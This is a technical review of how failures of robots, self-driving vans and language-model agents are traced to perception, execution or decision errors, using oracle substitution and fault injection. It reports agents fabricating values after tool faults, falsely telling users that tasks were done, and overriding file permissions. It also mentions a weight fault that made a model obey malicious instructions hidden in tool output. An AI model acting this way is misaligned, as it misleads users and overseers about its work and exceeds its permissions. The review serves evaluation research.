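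The two remaining cases involved road users hidden behind other vehicles. In one, the van was turning left when an oncoming car emerged from behind a bus, too late for the van to brake. The perception software had correctly reported everything the sensors could detect, so the researchers blamed the planner for not allowing for hidden traffic. Even without detecting the car, the van had enough information to infer that something might be behind the bus.

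The clearest actuation failures were three lost connections between the software and the vehicle, which made up only 10% of the total. Two occurred while the van was steering, and it nearly hit the edge of the road. The third left it stuck at a traffic light. A count of causes gives the two near-collisions the same weight as the six deadlocks behind parked cars, which were safe stops.

In another six cases, the software needed no repair. The safety driver took over even though the recordings showed the van driving safely and legally, usually while approaching an object it had in fact detected. California's reports may contain many such cases, but nobody can identify them without the recordings.

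On one highway stretch, however, the van's estimate of its own position drifted by about two metres, and the researchers could not tell from the recordings whether the sensor had delivered bad measurements or the software had processed good ones badly. They suspected the satellite positioning, mainly because the fault occurred only once.

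## Testing an agent with perfect perception or perfect execution supplied

In oracle substitution, an experimenter replaces one component's output with the correct output to see how much of the failure disappears. The oracle is whatever supplies the correct output, usually the simulator or a person. For example, Seegert and colleagues could have investigated the unexplained drift in their van's position by repeating the drive in a simulator and giving the software correct satellite measurements. If the drift had disappeared, they would have known that the measurements were at fault.

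### Four runs of the same tasks

The full experiment has two switches. The agent uses either its own perception or perfect perception, and either its own execution or perfect execution. Suppose that a robot attempts the same 100 tasks under all four combinations, with these success rates:

| | Own execution | Perfect execution |
|---|---|---|
| Own perception | 30% | 45% |
| Perfect perception | 50% | 90% |

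Perfect perception adds 20 points if the robot keeps its own execution, but 45 if its execution is already perfect. Perfect execution adds 15 points alone and 40 when it comes last. The two separate gains total 35 points, yet both oracles together add 60. The interaction is the difference:

$$90 - 50 - 45 + 30 = 25$$

In the special case from linear control, where the costs of two faults added exactly, this figure was zero.

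Counting tasks explains the 25-point interaction. Assume for now that a correct output never spoils a task the robot would otherwise have completed. Of the 60 tasks that the two oracles rescue together, let *n* be the number that either oracle alone could rescue. The perception oracle rescues 20 tasks and the execution oracle 15, each including those *n*. One oracle is therefore enough for 35 − *n* tasks, and the other 25 + *n* need both. The interaction is the number of tasks that need both oracles minus the number that either alone could rescue, which is (25 + *n*) − *n* = 25. At least 25 of the tasks therefore have both a perception problem and an execution problem, so they have no single cause.

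Some interaction is likely whenever a task requires both seeing and acting correctly, even if perception and execution problems occur independently. If they did, the robot would succeed without help in 0.9 × (50/90) × (45/90) = 25% of tasks, and the interaction would be 20 points.

An evaluator who wants one number each for perception and execution can average the gain from repairing that component first and the gain from repairing it last. This average is the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint gain. Perception gets (20 + 45)/2 = 32.5 points and execution gets (15 + 40)/2 = 27.5, which add up to the 60 points gained from making both repairs. Credit for tasks that need both repairs is split equally. This is a reasonable convention, but neither repair would raise success by its Shapley value in either order.

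*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) uses the same rule to divide credit among an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. *SkillShapley* (2026) applies it to the steps of a language model agent's skills, and warns that removing one step from a tightly coupled sequence may make the whole sequence fail. A large value may therefore show only that the step is necessary. A robot's camera and motors are coupled in this way. Shapley values can also be negative. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components on a question-answering benchmark and found that adding a planning component lowered the score by 0.029 on average.

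The last 10% of tasks fail even with both oracles. If the oracles are perfect and the tasks are possible, these failures must come from decision errors. Better decisions could raise the success rate by more than 10 points, though, because a robot that looked twice or chose an easier grip might complete some of the other tasks without any oracle.

### From speech and vision programs to a web agent

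Oracle substitution is much older than language model agents. In the 1990s, speech researchers tested language-understanding programs on correct transcripts as well as on a speech recogniser's output. By the early 2010s, computer vision researchers were studying programs that worked in steps, such as finding body parts in a photograph and then assembling them into a person. To find the weak step, they had people do one step at a time in place of the program.

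*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a web agent called SeeAct. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, took a screenshot and described the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button. A grounding step then matched the description to an element of the page. In the oracle version, people did this matching by reading the description and picking the element it referred to.

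On 90 tasks on live websites, human grounding raised success by about a third, from 37.8% to 51.1%, or 12 more tasks. On stored copies of the pages, where a task counted only if every step matched a recorded solution, it quadrupled success, from 3.3% to 13.3%. Zheng and colleagues think the test on stored pages understates success because a task can often be completed in more than one way.

Human grounding resembles perfect execution because it makes each click land where the model intended, but it also partly repairs perception. Zheng and colleagues examined 100 grounding errors from a version of SeeAct that drew numbered boxes on the screenshot. In 54% of them the model made up a box or label, and in the other 46% it found the right element but gave the wrong label. Both kinds of error are misreadings of the picture. Nobody supplied perfect perception of the whole page, so the 48.9% of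 tasks that still failed with human grounding may include both misread pages and poor choices.

### A household robot with a perfect planner or a perfect body

*PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports all four combinations for a simulated household robot, but divides the robot into a planner and a body. The planner is a vision-language model that looks at the camera images every five seconds and chooses the next step. It can also operate appliances directly through software calls. The body is a VLA that carries out the physical steps.

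The perfect planner issues the correct steps, and the perfect body uses scripted movements that always work. The score is the average share of the plan that the robot completes before the first step it misses. With one of the VLAs (π0.5), the results on 40 tasks were:

| | Own body | Perfect body |
|---|---|---|
| Own planner | about 9% | 34% |
| Perfect planner | 24% | 100% |

The perfect planner adds 15 points alone and 66 when added to the perfect body, while the perfect body adds 25 points alone and 76 when added to the perfect planner. Together they add 91 points, and the interaction between them accounts for 51, more than half. Part of the interaction comes from the scoring, which stops counting at the first missed step, so steps the perfect body completes after a planning mistake don't count.

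Testing with only perfect plans might have misled an evaluator into concluding that the planner was good enough, because they made almost no difference when the robot could not use software calls (6.3% with them, 6.6% without). With perfect execution, the same planner still completed only about a third of the plan, and the best planner in the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, reached only 57.3%.

Splitting the agent into planner and body does not separate perception from action, because the planner both interprets what it sees and decides what to do, and the VLA also uses the cameras to guide its movements. In runs without software calls, 109 of the 111 display values the planner reported were right, but it recognised only 9 of 119 completed navigation and picking steps as complete. It also switched instructions too soon. Of the instructions it replaced, it dropped more than 80% after five seconds,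 although the VLAs typically needed more than 20 seconds to pick something up.

A perfect plan corrects both problems at once. Pyo and colleagues could separate them by giving the planner accurate reports of when each step was complete, while still letting it choose the next step.

### Changing what the agent knows

Lim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, start with perfect perception and make it worse. Their agents do chores in simulated apartments. Instead of camera images, an agent receives the simulator's own list of visible objects, and any action that meets the simulator's conditions works. Execution therefore stays perfect throughout. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, attempted 45 tasks with different versions of the list:

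| Objects the agent is told about | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| All visible objects | 74 |
| 20% missing at random | 72 |
| 40% missing at random | 64 |
| Those a vision model recognises | 62 |

The drop from 74% to 72% amounts to only about one task. An agent can often make up for a missing object by moving closer and looking again. The vision model did slightly more harm than losing 40% of the objects at random, even though the simulator converted each object type the model recognised into the exact objects in view. Lim and colleagues explain that the model's errors were systematic. It might miss the refrigerator in a task that depends on it, and would likely miss it again on a second look. Removing objects at random is therefore a poor way to simulate the errors of a real vision system.

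The agent also had a complete inventory of the objects in each room, which may have reduced the effect of the gaps. Without the inventory, success fell to 60%, lower than for any list in the table. Lim and colleagues classify the inventory as memory, but this report counts its removal as degraded perception because it is true information about the world that the agent did not have to gather.

Agents given perfect perception still failed 26% of the tasks. People succeeded at 92% of the same tasks, so most of these failures were avoidable. One typical failure was a decision error, in which a model was told "I'm tired" and went to a sofa instead of a bed.

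Supplying perfect perception can also produce no gain because the test images are easy. In Wei and AbdAlmageed's *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (2026), a program plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. It solved 596 of 600 problems from images and also 596 when given the true positions. On a set of 100 problems with blurred images, the same perception module led to only 59 solutions. The lack of gain on clear images is therefore little evidence of how the program would perform with a dirty lens.

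Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ActOR*, added a wall-mounted camera to help a humanoid robot clear up operating rooms. The camera supplies more information, but the robot still has to interpret it. In simulated trials where the robot could not see all its targets at the start, successes rose from 40 to 48 out of 60, and the average number of searches per trial fell from 1.05 to 0.12.

Failures related to perception fell from 13 to 1 in these trials, but successes rose by only eight. If each failed trial had one recorded cause, other failures must have risen from 7 to 11. Some trials may have had two problems, so that a robot that could now find the object went on to fumble it. With so few trials, the rise could also be due to chance.

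The system succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with a real robot in a mock operating room. Five of the six failures occurred because the vision model, even with the extra camera, missed or misidentified the bottle the robot had to throw away.

Zhang and colleagues tested execution separately by letting a simulated robot retry or replan after a failed movement, which raised success from 46.7% to 83.3%. The movements still fail as often as before, so this isn't perfect execution. The robot finds out that they failed and can respond, so part of the gain comes from better information about its own actions. The two experiments placed the objects and the robot differently, so their results can't be combined into a two-by-two table.

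### One responsible capability per failure

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, automate the search for a cause. Their tool, CanTest, tests agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated homes. It has four oracles, and the last column gives the share of failures that each one repaired across three agents:

| Capability | Source of the correct output | Failures repaired (%) |
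|---|---|---|
| Perception | An image-labelling model | 84–86 |
| Memory | A record of what was visible earlier | 81–84 |
| Planning | A program with the full map | 86–90 |
| Decision | The agent's own planned action | 95–97 |

CanTest has no oracle for actuation, so it could not identify a blocked wheel as the cause of a failure. Its decision oracle checks only whether the agent did what it had planned. CanTest therefore counts a bad plan as a planning error, although it could be a decision error in this report's terms.

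When a run fails, CanTest corrects one output at one step and lets the agent continue from there. If the run now succeeds, the tool records that error as failure-inducing. Chen and colleagues' formal definition gives every failure exactly one responsible capability, but their appendix allows a run to contain several failure-inducing errors and attributes the failure to the earliest. The single cause therefore comes from a tie-breaking rule. For example, if an agent misreads a doorway at step 3 and plans a bad route at step 10, and correcting either error would save the run, CanTest reports only a perception failure.

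The rule does not help when a run needs two repairs. No single correction would make such a run succeed, so there is no earliest failure-inducing error to choose. In the worked example, at least 25 of the 70 failures were of this kind.

The repair rates of 81% to 97% are also puzzling, because repeating a correction should work nearly every time if CanTest attributes a failure to an error only when correcting that error makes the run succeed. Chen and colleagues take the rates as evidence that their oracles are accurate. The runs that still failed may have contained a second fault, or the agent may have behaved differently when it ran again.

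A successful repair does not prove that the repaired capability was defective. The planning oracle uses the full map, so it could guide an agent to its destination even if the agent misread a doorway. Pilots of a 737 MAX similarly regained control by switching off a trim motor that was working properly. A stronger test of CanTest would be to inject a known fault into one capability and check whether the tool identifies it.

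### False reports that raised success

The task counts in the worked example were calculated on the assumption that correct information never does harm. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found an agent that did better with false information. They used a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four joints, each with two possible positions. Whether a joint can move depends on the positions of the others, and the agent must learn these dependencies by trial and error. It succeeds if it moves a target joint within 20 steps.

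In a simulated version, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, chose which joints to move and received a written description of their positions. With a set probability, the description reversed the outcome of the last action, while the lockbox worked normally. Zenkri and Brock ran 30 trials at each of seven probabilities from 0% to 60%. GPT-4o solved 23.3% of trials when every report was true. Success peaked at a 40% probability of a false report, when it solved roughly two-thirds of trials, about 2.85 times the original rate, and fell at higher probabilities.

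The proposed explanation is that false reports break up repetition. If GPT-4o tries to move a locked joint, nothing moves, so the next true description is the same as the last one and the model tends to repeat itself. A false report that the joint moved changes the description, which may lead the model to try something new.

The data fit this explanation. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever a sequence of at least three actions appeared twice in a trial. About 80% of trials with true reports contained a loop, and the figure was about 26% lower when 40% of outcomes were reported falsely. Loops were negatively correlated with success (−0.69). But this does not prove that fewer loops caused the improvement, since false reports also change everything else the model infers. A more direct test would keep the reports true and forbid repeated sequences.

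A comparison with an agent that picks joints at random would also help. When an outcome has only two possibilities, a report that is false 40% of the time is not much better than a coin toss. GPT-4o did best when the reports contained almost no information, so its higher score may come more from varied guessing than from problem solving.

Supplying the true positions had a much smaller effect on a real robot arm. Another OpenAI model, o1, solved 8 of 10 trials whether it received colour images, colour images with depth, or the true positions. It reached that rate within 11 steps with colour images and 15 with the true positions. It misjudged the result of an action about 22% of the time with colour images, and still did so about 5% of the time when it had the true positions in writing. Because the true positions slowed o1 but did not reduce its final success rate, the evidence for a large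 effect comes only from the GPT-4o simulation. Zenkri and Brock note that neither model is still state of the art.

Better information can't hurt an agent that uses the best available strategy, as long as getting the information takes no resources. Given true reports, such an agent could falsify 40% of them at random and do as well as it would have with the false ones. The lockbox results are consistent with this because GPT-4o was not using the best strategy, and the false reports partly made up for its decision error. A hand-written strategy based on how people solve such puzzles used the true positions and opened the lockbox every time.

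An oracle test, however, measures the agent as it is. For GPT-4o, replacing the noisiest useful reports with true ones would lower success by about 43 points, so perception's contribution would appear negative. Lim and colleagues describe their perfect-perception results as an upper bound for each model, but they are an upper bound only if the model uses the reports well. The lockbox figures are still no reason to install a worse sensor, because preventing the loops while keeping the reports true would address the decision error directly.

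## Language model agents given wrong tool results or refused tool calls

GPT-4o could not tell from the lockbox's reports which ones were false. Language model agents that use software tools are often in the same position, because a database query can return half its rows and still look complete. At other times the tool returns an error message or refuses to act. In several experiments from 2026, researchers injected both kinds of fault, and agents coped much better when there was an error message. It is harder to say whether agents cope better with perception faults or with action faults, because most of the action faults in these experiments came with an error message and most of the perception faults did not.

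### Truncated data and refused access

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* describes RetryRealistic, a test environment with real files, small databases, a local web server and a command line. Its 30 tasks take several steps each, and every task has a known answer and an alternative route if a tool fails. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2,100 runs, each with one of nine types of fault. They graded a final answer as correct, as an honest failure (the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result) or as a fabrication (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact). Some of the results, pooled over the four models, are:

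| Fault | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Login required | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Database locked | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |
| Malformed output | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Truncated data | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |

In these cases, "fabrication" can refer to either a perception failure or a decision error. In one example, an agent received only half of the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the true figure was $48,750. The sum was right for the rows it had received, so the agent passed on a perception failure without inventing anything. When an agent is denied permission to read a file, its input shows that the read failed, so stating a figure anyway is a decision error.

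The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the effect of truncation. In 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, truncation changed nothing, for instance because the query returned only one row. If none of those 84 runs ended in a fabrication, the rate among the other runs could be as high as 56%.

The 78.1% rate of honest failure after permission denials partly reflects how hard that fault was to get around. The researchers normally stopped agents from changing a file's permissions. When they allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on this fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while that of Llama-3.1-8B rose only from zero to 4.2%. (Whether an agent ought to override a permission is another matter.)

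The cleanest test used the same tool and the same point in the task every time, and changed only what the tool returned:

| Tool's reply | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| Denial | 60.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

Honest failures were about equally common in all three cases. Agents fabricated less often and answered correctly more often after a denial than after partial data, probably because the denial prompted them to try the alternative route. The size of the benefit varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial, while the rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 37% and 33%.

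The researchers conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. However, this conclusion relies heavily on one fault, truncated data. Fabrication rates range from 6% to 16% across the other eight faults, but from 6% to 26% across the four models when all faults are included. Taken separately, the type of fault explains about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%, so most of the variation comes from something else, such as the task or chance.

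### Reasoning steps and instructions to be honest

The researchers also ran the same tasks without letting the agents reason step by step before acting. The share of correct answers barely changed (45.6% with reasoning, 45.5% without), but fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% when the data was truncated. The reasoning had therefore mainly helped agents recognise that they had failed.

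In another version, agents had instructions to report unavailable data and never to state a value that had not come from a tool. For permission denials, the fabrication rate fell from 15% to 6%, but for truncated data it went from 38% to 40%. An agent that adds up truncated rows is following the instructions as far as it can tell, because every number it adds came from a tool.

Repeating the faulty call would not have helped much either, because truncated and malformed data were persistent faults and a repeated call returned degraded data again. Agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of the 609 runs with these faults.

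### Noticing, replanning and recovering

An agent that misses a problem needs a different remedy from one that notices it but cannot get around it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) therefore scored separately whether the agent treated the tool's result as a problem, whether its next action differed from the one that failed, and whether the task ended in the right state.

The experiment used 24 tasks from an established benchmark, covering simulated file systems, share trading, travel booking and similar services. It compared three pairs of models, each with a reasoning version and an ordinary one: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. In each of 1,920 trials, Kraishan injected one of four faults or none. The silent fault returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number shifted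 by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. A language model judged from the agent's own text whether the agent had noticed a fault, without knowing whether there had been one.

| Fault | Agent noticed a problem (%) | Same final state as a fault-free run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 63.3 |
| Timeout | 91.6 | 59.6 |
| Missing tool | 91.2 | 39.9 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2 | 59.2 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8 | 60.4 |

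Agents reported a problem for 91.3% of the faults that produced an error message and 58.8% of those that returned a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials where the call had succeeded. If they raise false alarms at that rate whatever the tool returns, they detected only about 44% of the wrong values, compared with 88% of the explicit errors.

Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the final state with the one the same model had reached on that task without a fault. This avoids blaming the fault when the model could not do the task anyway. But two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and compared with that baseline, only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. Kraishan attributes this to the fact that retrying cannot restore a lost tool, although the paper also describes later calls as behaving normally. If the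 tool did stay unavailable, the comparison does not separate the effect of the type of fault from the effect of how long it lasted.

Wrong values may also do more harm than the table shows. If an agent reads a false account balance and repeats it to the customer, it has misinformed her, but the trial can still count as recovered because the database is unchanged. A score based on the final state easily misses such perception faults.

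The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two types did not clearly differ in recovery. A single score would have shown them as equally good. The result on noticing seems to conflict with RetryRealistic, where reasoning reduced fabrication, possibly because Kraishan's measure counts an agent as noticing a problem only if it says so, and a reasoning model may say less in its visible reply.

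Kraishan also asked two of the models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, which made no measurable difference to noticing. A more explicit warning worked better in ToolMaze, a benchmark that Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, ran on nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its faults are either loud or silent, and either temporary or permanent. When the prompt warned that tools might fail and suggested ways to recover, the average recovery rates were:

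| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong output without an error | 28% | 18% |

Recovery here includes sensibly giving up on an impossible task. The lack of an error message lowered recovery by 54 points for temporary faults and by 21 for permanent ones, an average of 37. The drop for permanent faults is smaller partly because agents seldom recovered from them even with an error message.

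The warning's effect varied greatly between models. For temporary silent faults, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's task success from 6.75% to 43.25% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%, but MiniMax-M2.7 stayed at about 9%. Some wrong outputs may also be easier to recognise than others. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a negative stock count, which is obviously impossible, whereas half a list can look complete.

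*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) found much smaller effects with simpler tasks, such as booking a meeting, and two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses and 93.75% with rate limits. With 80 runs for each fault, the best and worst results differ by only four runs. The larger reported drop, from 96.9% to 88.1%, came from rewording the tasks.

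### An update reported as successful

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests four faults, including the silent no-op in the flight booking, where the server reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged. It uses the airline and retail parts of τ-bench and five models: a DeepSeek Flash model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

Suppose the agent tells the customer that she is on the 15:30 flight. The message is the same whether the agent had read the unchanged reservation and ignored it or had never checked it. For each run, He and colleagues therefore record when the agent has seen enough to refute the false report and when it first uses the reported fact, for example in a message to the customer or in a later tool call that depends on it. A call that only checks the reservation does not count as a use. An agent relied on the false report despite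 contrary evidence only if the evidence came first.

In 101 of 141 runs, the agent adopted the false report, meaning that it treated the update as real at least once. The refutation eventually appeared in 44 of those runs, but in only 17 did it appear before first use. Adding up the results for each model gives:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Adopted the false report |
|---|---|---|
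| Before first use | 57 | 17 |
| Only after first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

All 84 agents that did not see the refutation in time adopted the false report, while most of those that saw it did not. This comparison alone does not prove that rereading the reservation made the difference, because the more careful models also reread it more often. GPT-5.6 Luna reread it first in all 29 of its runs, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro never did in 30. However, when He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation, the number that saw the refutation in time fell from 54 to zero in 115 matched runs, and the number that adopted the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

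Refuting the false report after the agent had first used it still had some value. In 26 of 27 such runs, the agent no longer endorsed the report at the end, although it had not necessarily repaired the booking. Of the 17 agents that saw the refutation first and adopted the report anyway, 14 still endorsed it at the end.

Agents can also accept a false result when they have the evidence to reject it. Another fault changed the date of a return flight to one before the outbound flight. The agents adopted the false date in all 149 runs, even though both dates were in the same record.

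### A command altered on the way to the tool

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a more direct action fault. After the agent issued its first tool call, the software changed one argument to another valid value, so a request for the weather in London might return the weather in Manchester. The returned information is then accurate, but it isn't what the agent requested.

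Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs, with and without the change, on seven mostly older models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and o3-mini. With the change, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among pairs where the calls in the altered run produced no errors, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The change turned 286 right answers into wrong ones, and in 157 of those cases the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument.

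Gemini 2.0 Flash was almost unaffected, but only because it made no tool call in 165 of its 175 altered runs. It was wrong about 95% of the time with or without the fault, so a ranking based only on the size of the drop would have rated it the most robust of the seven.

### Agents that did not look

When an agent fails to check a fact, its mistake is closer to a decision error than a perception error, provided that it had a working way to check and a reason to use it. The agent lacks information, as it would in a perception failure, but the remedy is to change its behaviour. The controller that always commanded zero, and so received only noise from its sensor, had a similar problem.

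*Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) compares two kinds of failure, reading too little and making errors after reading, in agents that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. A search returns short extracts, and the agent must issue a separate command to read a passage in full. In 12,000 runs with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, the agents gave 3,807 wrong answers. About half showed signs of too little reading alone, while about a fifth came after the agent had read relevant evidence and showed no such signs. Another 11% to 13% showed both problems. This comparison probably overstates the role of too little reading, because one of the three question sets lacked the labels needed to identify errors made after reading.

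Roh and Han then blocked any answer until the agent had read at least one passage. On questions that GPT-5-mini would otherwise have answered without reading, accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points. Supplying the same text without making the agent read it produced less than half of that gain, so missing text can't be the whole explanation. Being sent back to choose a passage may also have led the agent to keep searching.

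Experience with a tool can make agents check it less. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, complete a task with a calendar, task list or mail tool. They then changed one detail of the tool without announcing it and set a similar task. For example, they renamed the calendar's participants field from "attendees" to "guests". The tool still accepted calls using the old name and reported success, but it ignored the participants.

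When the documentation was complete, agents with no earlier task succeeded 88% to 100% of the time, depending on how they could learn of the change. Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded only 26% to 49% of the time. They searched the documentation before their first attempt in at most 6% of runs, and in 347 of 348 failed runs they told the user that the task was done. The 49% came from runs where the agent could already see the new name in the current tool definition, so missing information does not explain the failures in those runs.

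An agent can also check the result and still be wrong about whether the task is complete. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) examines 21 false reports that a task was complete. Only one agent had not checked at all. Six found nothing at the target but reported success anyway, and four mistook a directory-wide total for the file they wanted. In five cases the work did finish, but after the 30-second deadline.

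*Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which an outside process undid the agent's database repair about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault. In each of those 11 runs, the agent had made a test write that succeeded in the brief interval before the fault returned, so its observation was accurate at that moment.

Compulsory checks can still help agents avoid false claims of success. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents sometimes declared a faulty computer-aided design complete. Making them measure the design first reduced such cases from 22 to 5 out of 156. *ToolFailBench* (2026) scores skipped tool calls separately from ignored results and fabricated output, so developers can see whether an agent needs to call tools more often or make better use of the results. The best of the 19 models tested used tools without any of these faults or unnecessary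 calls 86% of the time.

### Which faults are mixed

Several of these faults affect both what the agent knows and what it can do:

| Fault | Information | Action | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | Incomplete | Unaffected | No |
| Plausible wrong value | False | Unaffected | No |
| Refused file read | Missing | Blocked | Yes |
| Missing tool | Missing if the tool reads data | Blocked | Yes |
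| Renamed parameter, call rejected | Outdated tool description | Blocked | Yes |
| Altered argument | Accurate, but about the wrong thing | Altered | No |
| Suppressed update | False report of success | Blocked | No |

Truncated data and wrong values are purely perception faults. A missing tool is purely an action fault only if the tool writes data and never reads it. Software agents get nearly all their information through tool calls, so refusing a read call both blocks an action and keeps the agent from getting information.

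The table also shows that truncated data and permission denials differ both in what goes wrong and in whether the agent receives an error message, so comparing them is not a fair way to compare perception with action. A fairer experiment would use the same tasks to test a read fault and a write fault, each with and without an error message. SSCBench comes close, because its false return date and suppressed update both occur in airline bookings and neither produces an error message. But an agent can detect the false date by comparing two facts it already has, while it must make another call to detect the suppressed update.

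Evaluators can also misread mixed cases. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a test of agents from four providers, in which one provider's agent failed every task and the other three succeeded on the first attempt. The failing agent had no permission to write files, and the software automatically denied its writes without stopping the run. The agent also worked in its own temporary folder, outside the one the test checked. The researchers had caused both problems when they set up the test, and they nearly published the result as a finding about the provider's product.

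### Damage to the model itself

A hardware fault can also damage the part of the agent that makes decisions. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight (one of the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and left the tools intact. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B in 6,814 runs, more than 4,300 of them with a damaged weight.

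The average effect on success was small. On a set of smart-home tasks, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. Some damaged models repeated a single token until they reached their output limit, and no run recovered from this. Others issued malformed tool calls, which the tool could reject. The two Qwen models still completed the task in about a quarter of the runs with malformed calls, while Granite did so in 3.3%. The agent could correct itself by seeing that nothing had changed or by comparing its call with the tool's required format.

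A few damaged models wrote fluently and issued valid but wrong calls, such as one based on a misinterpreted number. Rubey and colleagues also chose one fault that had made Qwen3.6-27B obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, and ran the damaged model on the whole set of security tests. Such attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31%. Success on the ordinary tasks rose from 56% to 58%, so a test of ordinary task success would not have revealed the damage. This case is unusual, since random faults made almost no difference to attacks on average.

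These faults are not clearly decision errors, even though the tools worked and returned accurate data. The same network interprets the data and chooses the action, so when a damaged model acts on a misinterpreted number, the fault may have affected its interpretation, its choice or both.

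## Inferring the cause of a failure from the agent's log

Oracles and injected faults require many extra runs, and an airline investigating yesterday's wrong booking may have only the log. Another approach is to read the log and identify the step that caused the failure, without rerunning the agent. Developers have long done this by hand. Since 2025, researchers have been testing how well language models can do it, a task they call failure attribution.

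### The task and its two scores

Most of this research uses Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of language model agents. According to Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, 126 of the logs have at most ten steps, while the other 58 average 52 steps and reach 130. For each run, people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. (CanTest breaks ties in the same way.)

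Step accuracy is the share of logs for which a method identifies the labelled step, and agent accuracy is the share for which it identifies the labelled agent. Identifying the agent is easier because one agent may take many steps.

Suppose that a customer wants the cheapest afternoon flight. Flight 517 costs $130 and flight 602 costs $180.

1. The agent opens the list of flights.
2. It notes the prices as $230 for flight 517 and $180 for flight 602.
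3. It decides on flight 602.
4. It clicks the button for flight 602, and the click lands where the agent intended.
5. It tells the customer that she has the cheapest flight.

The decisive step is step 2, where the agent misread a price. *CoLFA* (2026) has its judge assess each action against the information available at that step. By that standard, the choice at step 3 was reasonable and the click at step 4 was correct.

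Other datasets use other rules. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a dataset of 220 failed runs. If the team of agents had included a price checker that missed the mistake, the checker would be to blame under TraceElephant's rule, because the run could still have been saved until then. Even experts applying the same rule disagree. Agreement between the TraceElephant annotators' first labels was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

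### How often language models find the step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best early step accuracy on Who&When was about 14%. That was little better than picking steps at random, which was right for about 16% of the short logs and 6% of the long ones in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

Current models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked models directly to name the step that caused the failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was the most accurate on short logs, at 52%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate on long ones, at 39%. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, first have a model map which steps use results from other steps. Their method found the labelled step in 52.7% of all 184 logs, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 steps or more.

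Scores are higher on *Who&When Pro* (2026). Its 12,326 failed runs each come from replaying a successful run up to some point and then injecting one error, so the error's location is known. DeFA locates the error in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text logs, and ReCast does so in 91.4% of its test logs after training on other logs from the same dataset.

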